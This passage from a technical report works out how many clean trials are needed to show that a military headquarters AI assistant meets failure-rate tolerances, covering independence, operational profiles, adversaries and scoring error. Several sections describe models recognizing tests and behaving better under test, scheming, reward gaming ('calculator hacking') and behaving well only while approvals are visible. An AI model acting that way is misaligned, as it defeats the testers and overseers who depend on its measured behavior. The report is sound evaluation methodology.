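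Take the earlier buyer, who is 75 percent confident that the assistant meets a goal of 1 in 10,000 and has a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. After a clean test, the buyer's confidence that the assistant is within the tolerance would be:

| Clean trials | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,050 | 95.0% | 93.7% | 89.0% |
| 3,500 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 90.4% |
| 5,500 | 99.8% | 97.5% | 89.5% |
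| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 91.0% | 67% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 9% |

If the buyer has a 5 percent doubt that the trials are independent, no number of clean trials will give 95 percent confidence. With a 1 percent doubt, confidence peaks at around 5,500 trials and then falls. An assistant that fails 1 time in 10,000 would have less than a 1 percent chance of completing 50,000 independent trials without a failure. A bad assistant whose trials were perfectly correlated would have a 99.9 percent chance, so a very long clean run starts to look like evidence of a fault in the test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may all be easy, the program that generates them may leave out the inputs that cause failures, or the scorer may miss failures.

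Even a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In one of their examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a 99 percent upper bound of 4.7 in 100,000 if the trials are certain to be independent. A 0.35 percent doubt that they are independent raises the bound to 1 in 10.

When a test produces no failures, suspecting negative correlation between trials hardly changes the conclusion. A tester who alternated hard and easy tasks might expect failures to alternate with successes, but a long run with no failures is evidence against that pattern. Salako and Zhao note that earlier work using classical statistics found tighter bounds under negative correlation, but their own method doesn't produce them.

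Tests without failures also remain useful evidence if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would pass a test of any length. In that case, confidence rises toward a limit set by the assessor's doubt. This reasoning could apply to a simple mail filter that blocks unapproved addresses, but hardly to a language model.

A few failures can even help, because if a system fails once and then succeeds thousands of times, its trials can't be perfectly correlated, and the buyer's confidence can eventually approach certainty. Each failure still adds a great deal to the testing required, and consecutive failures add more than isolated ones.

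These results are best read as a warning about causes that could affect every trial. The least favorable prior is extreme, and the model links each trial only to the one before it. That structure suits a controller reading a stream of measurements better than tasks written from shared templates. Fresh random inputs remove much of the reason to doubt independence. Running the same generator and scorer on a model known to be faulty would remove more, because a broken test would probably pass that model too.

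### What the test plan should fix

Planning should start with the number of distinct inputs, because it limits what the test can show. For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, testing the assistant requires 2,995 distinct tasks with one output each.

The plan should also fix how many outputs to sample per task and how to count them. If any failed output fails the test, repeating tasks can't raise the buyer's risk, and it catches more intermittent failures when new tasks are hard to obtain. But it raises the maker's risk. A model that fails 1 time in 10,000 on every task would pass 74 percent of the time with one output per task but only 41 percent with three.

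The plan should give the source of the inputs. A random draw from the headquarters' request log is best, and requests that recur in the log can recur in the test in the same proportion. If the tester uses templates, the plan should give the number of templates, the number of tasks from each, the assumed correlation, and the reason for assuming it. With ten tasks per template and a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model requires 429 templates, or 4,290 tasks, to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Deleting near-duplicates, as Larsen did with a measure of text similarity, removes repeated wording but not tasks that test the same weakness in different words.

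## Whether behavior under test predicts behavior in use

Drawing a fresh random task for every trial makes the trials independent, but the resulting bound applies only to the mix of tasks the tester drew from. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats measures 86 percent. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7 percent. A larger sample with the same mix would not correct either tester's error.

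A tester who knows nothing about how the test relates to use can't infer any limit on the failure rate in use from the test results. Kaur shows this with an extreme case in which all of a model's failures lie in a region of inputs that the test almost never samples but that makes up nearly all of use. A language model may also behave differently on the same task because it recognizes that it is being tested.

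### Mission profiles and operational profiles

Hardware testers describe conditions of use in a *mission profile*, which lists the events and conditions of one kind of mission and how long each lasts. The Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-781, the source of the statistical plans, recommends measuring temperature and vibration during an actual mission, where the equipment will be installed. If the equipment will be used on several kinds of mission, the tester combines their profiles in proportion to how often each mission is expected. In the handbook's example for a jet fighter, one type accounts for 40 percent of missions, three others for 25, 20 and 10 percent, and ferry flights for the remaining 5.

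An *operational profile* is the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system will meet in use. The handbook is little help in writing one for the headquarters assistant. For computers in an air-conditioned building, it sets a single temperature of 20°C and varies the supply voltage. Those conditions would test the server, but the ones that matter for the assistant are the requests people send and the data its tools return.

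| Part of a hardware profile | Counterpart for the assistant | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mission types and their shares | Task types, such as fuel checks and draft orders, and their shares | Several months of requests, sorted by type |
| Temperature and vibration | Missing records, conflicting databases, tools that time out | Tool and database logs |
| Supply voltage above and below normal | Terse, misspelled or ambiguous requests | The original wording of messages |
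| Periods switched on and off | Length of tasks and number of exchanges | Session records |
| Transport, storage and deployment | Routine work, exercises and crises | Exercise records and officers' estimates |

The tester also needs to know how often these conditions coincide. Databases may conflict more often in a crisis, when officers are also more impatient. Wiesbrock proposes specifying how often each condition occurs separately and describing the links between conditions with simple functions. An algorithm then computes the joint distribution. The worked example is obstacle detection for automatic trains, whose surroundings are probably much easier to list than the work of a headquarters.

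The size of the request log limits how low a tolerance the profile can support. At 500 tasks a day, a month's log holds 15,000 requests. By the rule of three, a type of request that never appears in the log could still make up as many as 1 in 5,000 requests. If the assistant failed on all of them, those failures alone would stay within a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 but would be 20 times what a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 allows. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 logged requests, or 20 months of traffic.

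No such log exists before officers start using the assistant. The program office would have to begin with messages officers send to human staff or requests to an earlier assistant, and officers may well ask for different things once they have the new one.

### The gap between test prompts and user requests

Kaur compared two public suites of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with language models. Kaur scored the similarity of texts both by shared words and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. On either measure, the test prompts had a similarity of nearly 0.2 to one another but less than 0.06 to the real queries. The two suites were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so passing both shows little about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

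A gap of this kind is unsurprising, since the suites consist of harmful requests, which most users don't make. Kaur notes that a suite could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would make this easy to check.

Measurements of text similarity show that a failure-rate bound from AdvBench doesn't automatically hold for ordinary traffic, but they don't show whether the rate in use is higher or lower. The rate of unsafe compliance is probably lower in use, because most ordinary requests give the model nothing to refuse.

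### Carrying a bound to a new mix of tasks

If the mix of tasks changes but the tasks of each type stay the same, a tester can recalculate the bound without repeating the test. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) worked out how to do this in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when certain events occur. Tests of these systems should include each kind of event in proportion to its frequency in operation, but those frequencies may be uncertain. At Britain's Sizewell B power station, engineers ran a protection system through 5,000 simulated events to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

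Their formula amounts to the earlier importance sampling bound, 3/n times the largest weight, where a type's weight is its share in use divided by its share in the test. It covers the worst case, in which every failure belongs to the type with the largest weight.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of 3,000 clean tests across five types, with only six tests of the rarest type. If the mix of types in use matches the mix in the test, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If the rarest type grows from 0.2 to 10.2 percent of use, the bound rises to 5.1 percent by the formula, or 4.0 percent by an exact calculation. Another 300 clean tests of that type would lower it to 0.22 percent. Adding 300 clean tests of every type, 1,500 in all, would keep it at 0.1 percent as long as no type's share grew by more than 10 percentage points.

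Suppose 30 of the assistant's 3,000 clean tasks contained out-of-limits requests, and a new liaison office then raises the share of such requests in traffic from 1 to 5 percent. The bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.5 percent. Another 120 clean trials with out-of-limits requests would bring it back to 0.1 percent and would cost about $70 with automated testing.

To use the formula, the tester must know the new share of each type, or at least an upper limit on it. The types must also cover everything that occurs in use. A new kind of task that makes up 2 percent of traffic and has had no tests raises the bound to at least 2 percent, because the assistant might fail on all of it. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest setting a minimum number of tests for every type, as protection that requires few extra tests. With 50 very rare types, five tests of each would add at most 250 to a set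 of 4,600 tests.

The hardest condition to check is that the failure rate within each type stays the same. For example, a new database at a headquarters might make fuel checks harder without changing their share of traffic, and the formula would give the same result.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

An attacker's inputs don't follow a fixed distribution, because the attacker looks for whatever input works and changes it when it stops working. Suppose the assistant leaks unit positions only when a request contains an odd combination of phrases that occurs in one ordinary task in a million. The assistant would pass a zero-failure test for a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 about three times in four, but a hostile user who discovered the combination could make it fail every time.

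A buyer can still test resistance to a specified kind of attacker. Each trial is then one complete attempt by a team with fixed time, access and equipment, as it was for audits. If none of 59 independent attempts produces a leak, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that such an attempt succeeds less than 5 percent of the time. At a week per attempt, the 59 attempts would take one team more than a year. The bound also doesn't cover a foreign intelligence service with better people and more time.

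### Accelerated tests without an acceleration law

Hardware testers often apply more stress than normal use would, to produce failures sooner. For failures that heat speeds up, they can convert the result back to normal conditions with the Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature:

acceleration factor = e^((E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test))

Here E is the activation energy of the process that causes the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, one hour at 125°C ages a component about as much as 78 hours at 55°C. The conversion works only if the same process causes the failures at both temperatures, so it would not apply if components failed at 125°C because their casings melted.

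Pan and colleagues, following earlier work by Hong and colleagues, describe three ways to accelerate testing of an AI system. A tester can run more task cycles, make the inputs harder with errors or hostile prompts, or make the environment harsher with faults in the tools. Running more cycles, as a laboratory does with parallel copies, doesn't change the failure rate per trial. The other two methods change it by an unknown amount. If a hostile prompt succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, the system's failure rate on ordinary tasks could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Pan and colleagues recommend such tests for studying how performance degrades and whether safeguards detect and contain failures, but give no formula for converting the results to failure rates in normal use.

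In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried something close to an acceleration law. They used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave in ChatGPT. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales relating earlier models' results on these prompts to their failure rates in ordinary use, then used it to predict the rate for a new model, GPT-5.4. A method based on ordinary conversations predicted more accurately for six of the nine kinds. When a behavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change correctly in only 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would give. The researchers had only a few earlier models to fit, so a better conversion may exist, but nobody has established one.

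### The arithmetic of evaluation awareness

A language model can often detect from the text it receives that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it would in use. A flare, by contrast, burns the same way whether a tester or a sailor strikes it. The closest hardware precedent for the model's behavior is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

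Suppose a model recognizes a share r of tests and never fails in those, while in real use it never suspects a test and fails at rate p. Each trial then ends in failure with probability (1 − r)p, so

upper bound in use = upper bound from the test / (1 − r)

| Share of tests recognized | Bound on the failure rate in use after 2,995 clean trials | Clean trials needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
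| 0% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 5,990 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 14,978 |
| 95% | 2% | 59,914 |
| 99% | 10% | 299,572 |
| 100% | None | No number is enough |

If a model recognizes 80 percent of the trials as tests, only about 600 of the 2,995 trials provide evidence about its behavior in use. If models recognize every trial, one that often fails in use passes as easily as one that rarely does.

The correction is smaller if recognition prevents only some failures, or if the model sometimes misclassifies real tasks as tests. If the model classifies a share r of test tasks and a share s of real tasks as tests, and behaves well in all of them, the tester multiplies the bound by (1 − s)/(1 − r). If r and s are equal, the bound doesn't change, so the tester needs to know how the two rates differ.

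r matters only for tasks on which the model would otherwise fail. If the model recognizes just 1 percent of tests, but that 1 percent contains all the out-of-limits requests, a clean test supports no bound for Failure B. Out-of-limits requests probably do look more like tests than a routine fuel check does.

### How often models recognize tests

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests developed with Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI. Scheming means pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In controlled tests, several leading models behaved in ways consistent with scheming, and the researchers tried an early training method to reduce it. Evaluation awareness makes it hard to judge whether such training works, because a trained model might scheme less in general or only when it recognizes a test.

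By March 2026, models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). The version of the post on OpenAI's site cites work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3.

The most informative figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites them from a document Anthropic published. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 detected 12.5 percent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 detected 45.5 percent. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A tester who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded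 that the newer model was much less aware of being evaluated.

If recognizing a test always prevented failure, 2,995 clean trials of Opus 4.6 would support a failure rate below about 1 in 980 when counting the trials where the model spontaneously mentioned being tested, and below about 1 in 545 when counting those where it said so after being asked. Neither count exactly measures how often the model recognized a test during the task, because it may recognize one without mentioning it, and a question afterwards may lead it to notice something it had missed.

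Donnelly and colleagues also measured how often Qwen3.5-27B voiced such suspicions in its reasoning. It mentioned that someone might be evaluating it on 14.0 percent of HarmBench requests and 7.5 percent of those in StrongREJECT, another suite of harmful requests. On WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, it did so 9.5 percent of the time. By the formula above, the difference between HarmBench and WildChat would raise the bound by only about 5 percent. (Some WildChat users were trying to break the model's safeguards, so its suspicion wasn't always mistaken.)

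A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to measure when the model doesn't state it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, found that all six internally distinguish evaluation from deployment at some layers. But a tester would need to know whether a model has made that distinction on a particular task. To see whether existing tools could detect this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activations with three families of methods, including ten simple classifiers. None of the methods was reliable, even though the trained model relied on fairly obvious cues.

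### Whether recognition changes behavior

The studies that Donnelly and colleagues review differ on how much a model's recognition of a test affects its behavior. In experiments that Apollo's Bronson Schoen and others published in 2025, adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another 2025 study, shifting models' awareness by altering their activations had effects that differed in size and even direction from one model to another. But in a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on their answers. The assumption that recognizing a test prevents every failure is therefore a worst case, and a buyer has no standard correction to apply to a new model.

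A tester could measure how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its failure rate by running the same tasks in two versions, one of which looks more like a test. This works for common failures, but rare ones require many more tasks. If suspicion halves a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the tester would need about 37,000 tasks in each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. With automated two-minute tasks, this would cost about $44,000 in total. If the model doesn't fail in either version, it may be safe in both or may have recognized both as tests. Running the comparison on a positive control, a model known to behave differently when it suspects a test, would at least show whether the method can detect such a difference.

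The change also has to affect what the model believes. When Donnelly and colleagues told their trained model that it was in an evaluation, its use of the § symbol rose from 5.0 to 94.3 percent on HarmBench but only from 0 to 6.3 percent on AgentHarm, where the model uses tools. The training may not have carried over to tasks with tools. In another suite of such tasks, the original model voiced suspicion in 13.5 percent of runs, but the trained one produced the symbol in only 0.2 percent. Whatever the reason, the method worked worst on the tasks most like those of the headquarters assistant.

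### Tests built from real conversations

The most promising way to address these problems is to build the test from records of use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in these tests as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. If those signs reflect what the models recognize, these tests need almost no correction for awareness.

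The predicted failure rates followed the real ones fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts gave the right direction in seven. On average, though, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the new model would fail as often as its predecessor.

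Williams and colleagues made their largest error on "calculator hacking", a way for a model to game its training reward. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2. The error could have misled a buyer, because the model would have had a 60 percent chance of passing a zero-failure test on the simulated conversations for a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. Its failure rate in use was 3.5 times that tolerance.

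Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than inaccurate copies of the tools. This is encouraging for a headquarters replacing one version of an assistant with another, but less so for one that has no conversations from an earlier version.

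The main results also leave out the traffic most like the assistant's. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and OpenAI's coding agent, and they used data only from people who had allowed it. They tested one reply at a time, whereas a trial of the assistant continues until its last action. To replay a logged request about fuel, a laboratory would have to restore the databases to their state that day or simulate them convincingly. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools for agents used within OpenAI.

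### Monitored limited deployment

A program office could also deploy the assistant at one headquarters and count failures there. Real officers would supply the tasks, so the profile would be right for that headquarters and the assistant would have no artificial test to recognize. Collecting 2,995 tasks would take less than a week, but human scoring would cost about $75,000. For a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, the supplier would probably replace the model long before the office had collected enough tasks.

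The failures would be real, so the office would need to limit their harm. Pan and colleagues recommend sending an agent's tool calls and external messages through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't disable, with responses ranging from extra logging to isolating the system. The checkpoint works well for Failure B, because a reviewer can stop a message to an unapproved address and still count it as a failure. It gives less protection against Failure A, because an officer might act on a false fuel report before anyone compares it with the log.

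The assistant may also behave better if it can tell that a person approves every message, and stop doing so when the approvals end. The calculation for a model that recognizes tests then applies here too, with supervised work in place of the test and unsupervised work in place of use. Keeping the approval step permanently would avoid that difference. A few quiet weeks at one headquarters are also poor evidence about behavior in a crisis, or at another headquarters with different work.

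### Model versions and configurations

Bishop and Povyakalo's formula can't extend a bound from one version of a model to the next, because it assumes that the failure rate within each type of task stays the same, and an update can change any of those rates. An update can also change how readily the model recognizes a test, as the figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggest, so a correction for test awareness measured on the old version may be wrong for the new one.

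Changes to the software around the model also require retesting. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with deliberate network faults in which an agent's reliability depended on both that software and the model. The tester should therefore record the model version, standing instructions, sampling settings, tools, permissions and databases used in a demonstration of the assistant. If the headquarters gives the assistant a second messaging channel in May, the tester needs new trials for Failure B, even if the supplier hasn't changed the model.

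## Whether scoring errors decide the result

Even if the tasks are realistic and the model behaves as it would in use, a clean test shows only that the *scorer* (the person, rule or model that decides whether a trial was a failure) reported no failures. The buyer bears the risk of missed failures, and the maker that of false alarms.

### How defense programs charge a failure

The Department of Defense handbook with the standard test plans recommends agreeing on a failure definition and scoring criteria before the test starts. A failure counts if a primary hardware or software malfunction keeps the item from meeting its specification. The only exceptions are failures caused by the test staff, equipment or facility. Testers should verify each reported failure by reproducing it or finding physical or electrical evidence, but they can't disregard one just because they couldn't verify it. SECNAV's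 *Reliability and Maintainability Engineering Guidebook* (2023), written for US Navy programs, also lists failure definitions and scoring criteria among the activities that improve a design during development.

Specifications for particular equipment go into more detail. *MIL-S-62469(AT)*, for a trailer in the Patriot air defense system, defines failure by the functions the trailer must perform on a mission, and separates mission-essential failures from others. *MIL-C-45975B(AR)*, for an Army cannon, gives scorers a series of yes-or-no questions. Scorers don't count a malfunction against the cannon if it resulted from abuse or another failure, or if the crew could fix it within five minutes with its own tools and parts. If a case is still in doubt, a scoring conference of users, developers and testers decides.

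Most of these rules have a counterpart for the headquarters assistant. If a bug in the laboratory's simulated database supplies a wrong fuel figure, the test facility is at fault, and the tester should discard every trial the bug affected, including those in which the assistant didn't fail. The five-minute rule might become a rule about corrections, such as excusing a false statement that the assistant retracts before the officer replies. A false statement still counts as a failure even if it doesn't recur when the tester reruns the task, because the log contains the original statement.

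Because one ruling can decide the result of a zero-failure test, members of the scoring conference should judge disputed trials mixed in with undisputed ones, without knowing how many are disputed.

A technician can usually tell whether a radio has failed by measuring its output and comparing it with the specification. But suppose the assistant writes "fuel is adequate across the brigade" after finding three battalions at 85 percent and one at 55. This could be a lie, an error or a reasonable summary, depending on what "adequate" means at that headquarters, what the officer asked, and whether an earlier message said that a fuel convoy was on its way.

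### Missed failures

Let s be the share of real failures that the scorer catches. A model with a failure rate of p then produces a recorded failure with probability sp in each trial, so a clean test limits sp rather than p. At 95 percent confidence,

upper bound ≈ 3 / (s × n)

With s at 0.8, a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,744 clean trials instead of 2,995. With s at 0.5, it takes 5,990.

The correction for failures the scorer misses has the same form as the one for a model that recognizes tests, and the two multiply. If recognizing the test prevents half of the failures and the scorer catches 80 percent of the rest, the test records 40 percent of the failures that would occur in use, so it needs 7,488 trials.

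A buyer who knows s, the share of failures that the scorer catches, can compensate for the missed ones with a longer test. But s has to be the average over the failures that this particular model makes. A scorer that catches nearly all crude false claims and hardly any subtle ones could have an s of 0.9 for a model whose false claims are mostly crude and 0.1 for one whose false claims are mostly subtle.

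### False alarms

Let f be the share of good trials that the scorer wrongly flags as failures. A model that never fails gets through n trials without a flag with probability (1 − f)^n. If f is 1 in 1,000, that model has a 5 percent chance of passing a 2,995-trial test, the same chance that a model with a failure rate exactly at the tolerance would have with a perfect scorer.

| False-alarm rate | Perfect model passes 299 trials (tolerance 1 in 100) | Passes 2,995 trials (1 in 1,000) | Passes 299,572 trials (1 in 100,000) |
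|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 74% |

A perfect model has at least a 95 percent chance of passing at a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 only if the false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 58,400. Demonstrating this would take about 175,000 good trials without a false alarm. By comparison, *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that researchers commonly compare *judges*, language models that score other models' answers, on a dataset of 300 examples.

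### Human review of flagged trials

The usual remedy is to have people check every flagged trial and count only the failures they confirm. If the scorer flags 1 in 1,000 good trials, a test of 2,995 trials would need about three reviews.

Reviewing flagged trials doesn't recover the failures the scorer missed, because nobody looks at the unflagged trials. It can also lower s, because reviewers may reject some real failures. If the scorer catches 90 percent of failures and the reviewers confirm 95 percent of those, the two steps together catch about 86 percent. The tester can offset this by setting the scorer to flag doubtful cases as well, but reviewers then have more trials to check.

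Spot checks of unflagged trials help little when failures are rare. If the model fails 1 trial in 1,000 and the scorer misses a fifth of the failures, a person who reads 300 unflagged trials has about a 6 percent chance of finding a missed failure.

### Estimating s from known failures

To measure s, the tester needs records already known to be failures. The scorer judges these mixed in with good records. If it catches all k known failures, the success-run formula applies with the scorer's misses counted as failures, and the 95 percent lower bound on s is 0.05^(1/k).

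| Lower bound on s | Known failures needed, all caught | Clean trials for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 3,744 |
| 90% | 29 | 3,328 |
| 95% | 59 | 3,152 |
| 99% | 299 | 3,025 |

The buyer's total risk stays within 5 percent if acceptance requires the scorer to catch all 14 known failures and the model to complete 3,744 trials without a flag. A scorer that catches less than 80 percent of failures has less than a 5 percent chance of catching all 14. With a scorer that catches at least 80 percent, a model whose failure rate equals the tolerance has at most a 5 percent chance of completing the trials without a flag.

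Natural examples of rare failures are expensive to collect. Flagged trials include only the failures that the scorer caught, so people have to score every record. For a model that fails 1 time in 1,000, finding 14 failures takes about 14,000 trials, or $350,000 at the earlier estimate of $25 a record. For a model that fails 1 time in 100,000, the cost would be $35 million.

Editing honest records takes less work. For example, deleting two of the four fuel queries from a log makes the claim to have checked all four false. These artificial failures may be easier to catch than the model's own.

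### Measured errors in scoring unsafe compliance

The most usable figures come from *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for language models that accept audio. People labeled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. The judge's sensitivity, s, is therefore at least 96 percent by the Clopper-Pearson method, so missed failures would lengthen a test by only about 4 percent. But the false-alarm rate of 13.7 percent would produce about 410 false flags in 2,995 trials without a failure.

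Automated judges do much worse on responses to attacks designed to defeat a model's safeguards. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four open-weight models given 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 responses, or 22 percent. Four other judges then scored a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average did only slightly better than chance.

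On a balanced set like this, accuracy equals (1 + s − f)/2, where s is the fraction of harmful responses the judge flags and f is the fraction of harmless responses it flags. A judge that is right 55 percent of the time therefore flags harmful responses only ten percentage points more often than harmless ones. It could catch 90 percent of harmful responses only by also flagging 80 percent of harmless ones. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

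Part of this result comes from how the responses were selected. People labeled only responses that the first judge had flagged, so the set leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to score and would be common in an ordinary test. The set also can't show how many failures the first judge missed.

Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for human labels. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1 percent, but most of these were clear refusals. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled full compliance, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 940 as refusals. If Haiku's labels were correct, Llama missed nearly a third of the most serious failures. Haiku also gave different labels to identical responses, in 0.44 percent of pairs from one model and 3.61 percent from another. Even the lower rate is more than four times a tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

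Judges can also differ on overall rates. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that take several messages, two newer judges gave success rates about 30 percent apart for two of the models tested. Even when totals are similar, they don't establish that a judge is accurate. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 responses unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. With those totals, GPT-4o could have missed anywhere from 0 to 136 of the responses that people marked unsafe.

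Scoring errors that hardly affect a comparison of models can still decide the result of a demonstration test. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared its main judge with three others on 467 responses to harmful requests. The other judges agreed with the main one on 84.8 to 91.2 percent of the responses. The protected model's compliance rate ranged from 1.96 to 2.82 percent depending on the judge, which didn't change the study's conclusions. But the 0.86-point difference is more than eight times the failure rate allowed by a test with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

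For Failure B, the scorer must apply the headquarters' written limits, which may differ from common ideas of harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or definition of safety departed from their existing assumptions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were generally poor at finding safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. Such a judge may fail to flag a message that gives unit positions to an unapproved address.

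But ordinary software can compare the address with the approved list and should make almost no mistakes. The tester needs a person or a model only when checking a limit requires judgment, such as deciding whether an officer needed to see a particular document.

### Why deception is harder to score

Comparable error rates for scorers of deception are hard to find. Measuring a detector's accuracy requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so labeling it requires knowing what the model believes and intends.

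In one test the researchers examine, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression, as if writing fiction. In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini held to this so firmly that they think the instruction probably changed its belief about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. A model's written reasoning can show that it lied when it states an intention to deceive, but labels based only on that reasoning would count all unstated deception as honest.

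Failure A doesn't depend on intent, but the scorer still needs a complete record of each query, what it returned, and what officers and standing instructions had told the model. The answer alone isn't enough, because a claim to have checked all four battalions reads the same whether it is true or false.

For example, if a morning report had already given the fuel levels of two battalions, "all four have enough fuel" could be a fair answer after two queries, but "I have queried all four" would still be false. If an officer had wrongly told the assistant that a colleague had checked the other two, a false claim might only repeat what the officer said, and the test plan should state whether that counts as a failure. This definition can also miss misleading omissions, since a summary that leaves out the one battalion short of fuel may contradict nothing in the log.

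The headquarters could make scoring easier by requiring the assistant to list its checks in a fixed format at the end of each task. Software could then compare the list with the log, but a person or model would still have to score the rest of the answer.

### Tolerances at which scoring errors matter more than sample size

A given false-alarm rate has a larger effect as the tolerance falls, whereas a given s weakens the bound by the same factor at every tolerance. Once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 23 percent of the tolerance, a perfect model is more likely to fail the zero-failure test than to pass it. Above that level, it is reasonable to say that scoring error outweighs sampling error.

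Suppose the scorer has the 13.7 percent false-alarm rate reported in *SARSteer*, and a human reviewer wrongly confirms 5 percent of the good trials it flags. About 1 good trial in 146 then counts as a failure, and a perfect model has only a 13 percent chance of passing at a tolerance of 1 in 100. If two reviewers must both confirm each failure, and their mistakes are independent, only about 1 good trial in 2,920 counts as a failure. The perfect model then passes 90 percent of the time at a tolerance of 1 in 100, 36 percent at 1 in 1,000, and almost never at 1 in 100,000. At tolerances stricter than about 1 in 680, scoring errors make it more likely to fail than pass. The 5 percent figure is an assumption, and two reviewers may well make the same mistake on a difficult case.

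For the part of Failure B that software can check against an approved list, sampling error should remain a larger problem than scoring error at all three tolerances. For limits that require judgment, scoring error probably becomes the larger problem at a tolerance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

If claims had a fixed format, part of Failure A could be almost as easy to score as an address check. For free-text answers, a tolerance of 1 in 100 is still manageable, because people can score all 299 trials for about $7,500 and collect 14 natural failures for about $35,000. Scoring error probably outweighs sampling error at 1 in 1,000, and almost certainly does at 1 in 100,000. In a test at 1 in 100,000, a scorer with a false-alarm rate of 13.7 percent would flag about 41,000 good trials. Reviewing each flag once would cost about $1 million, compared with $180,000 for the automated test.
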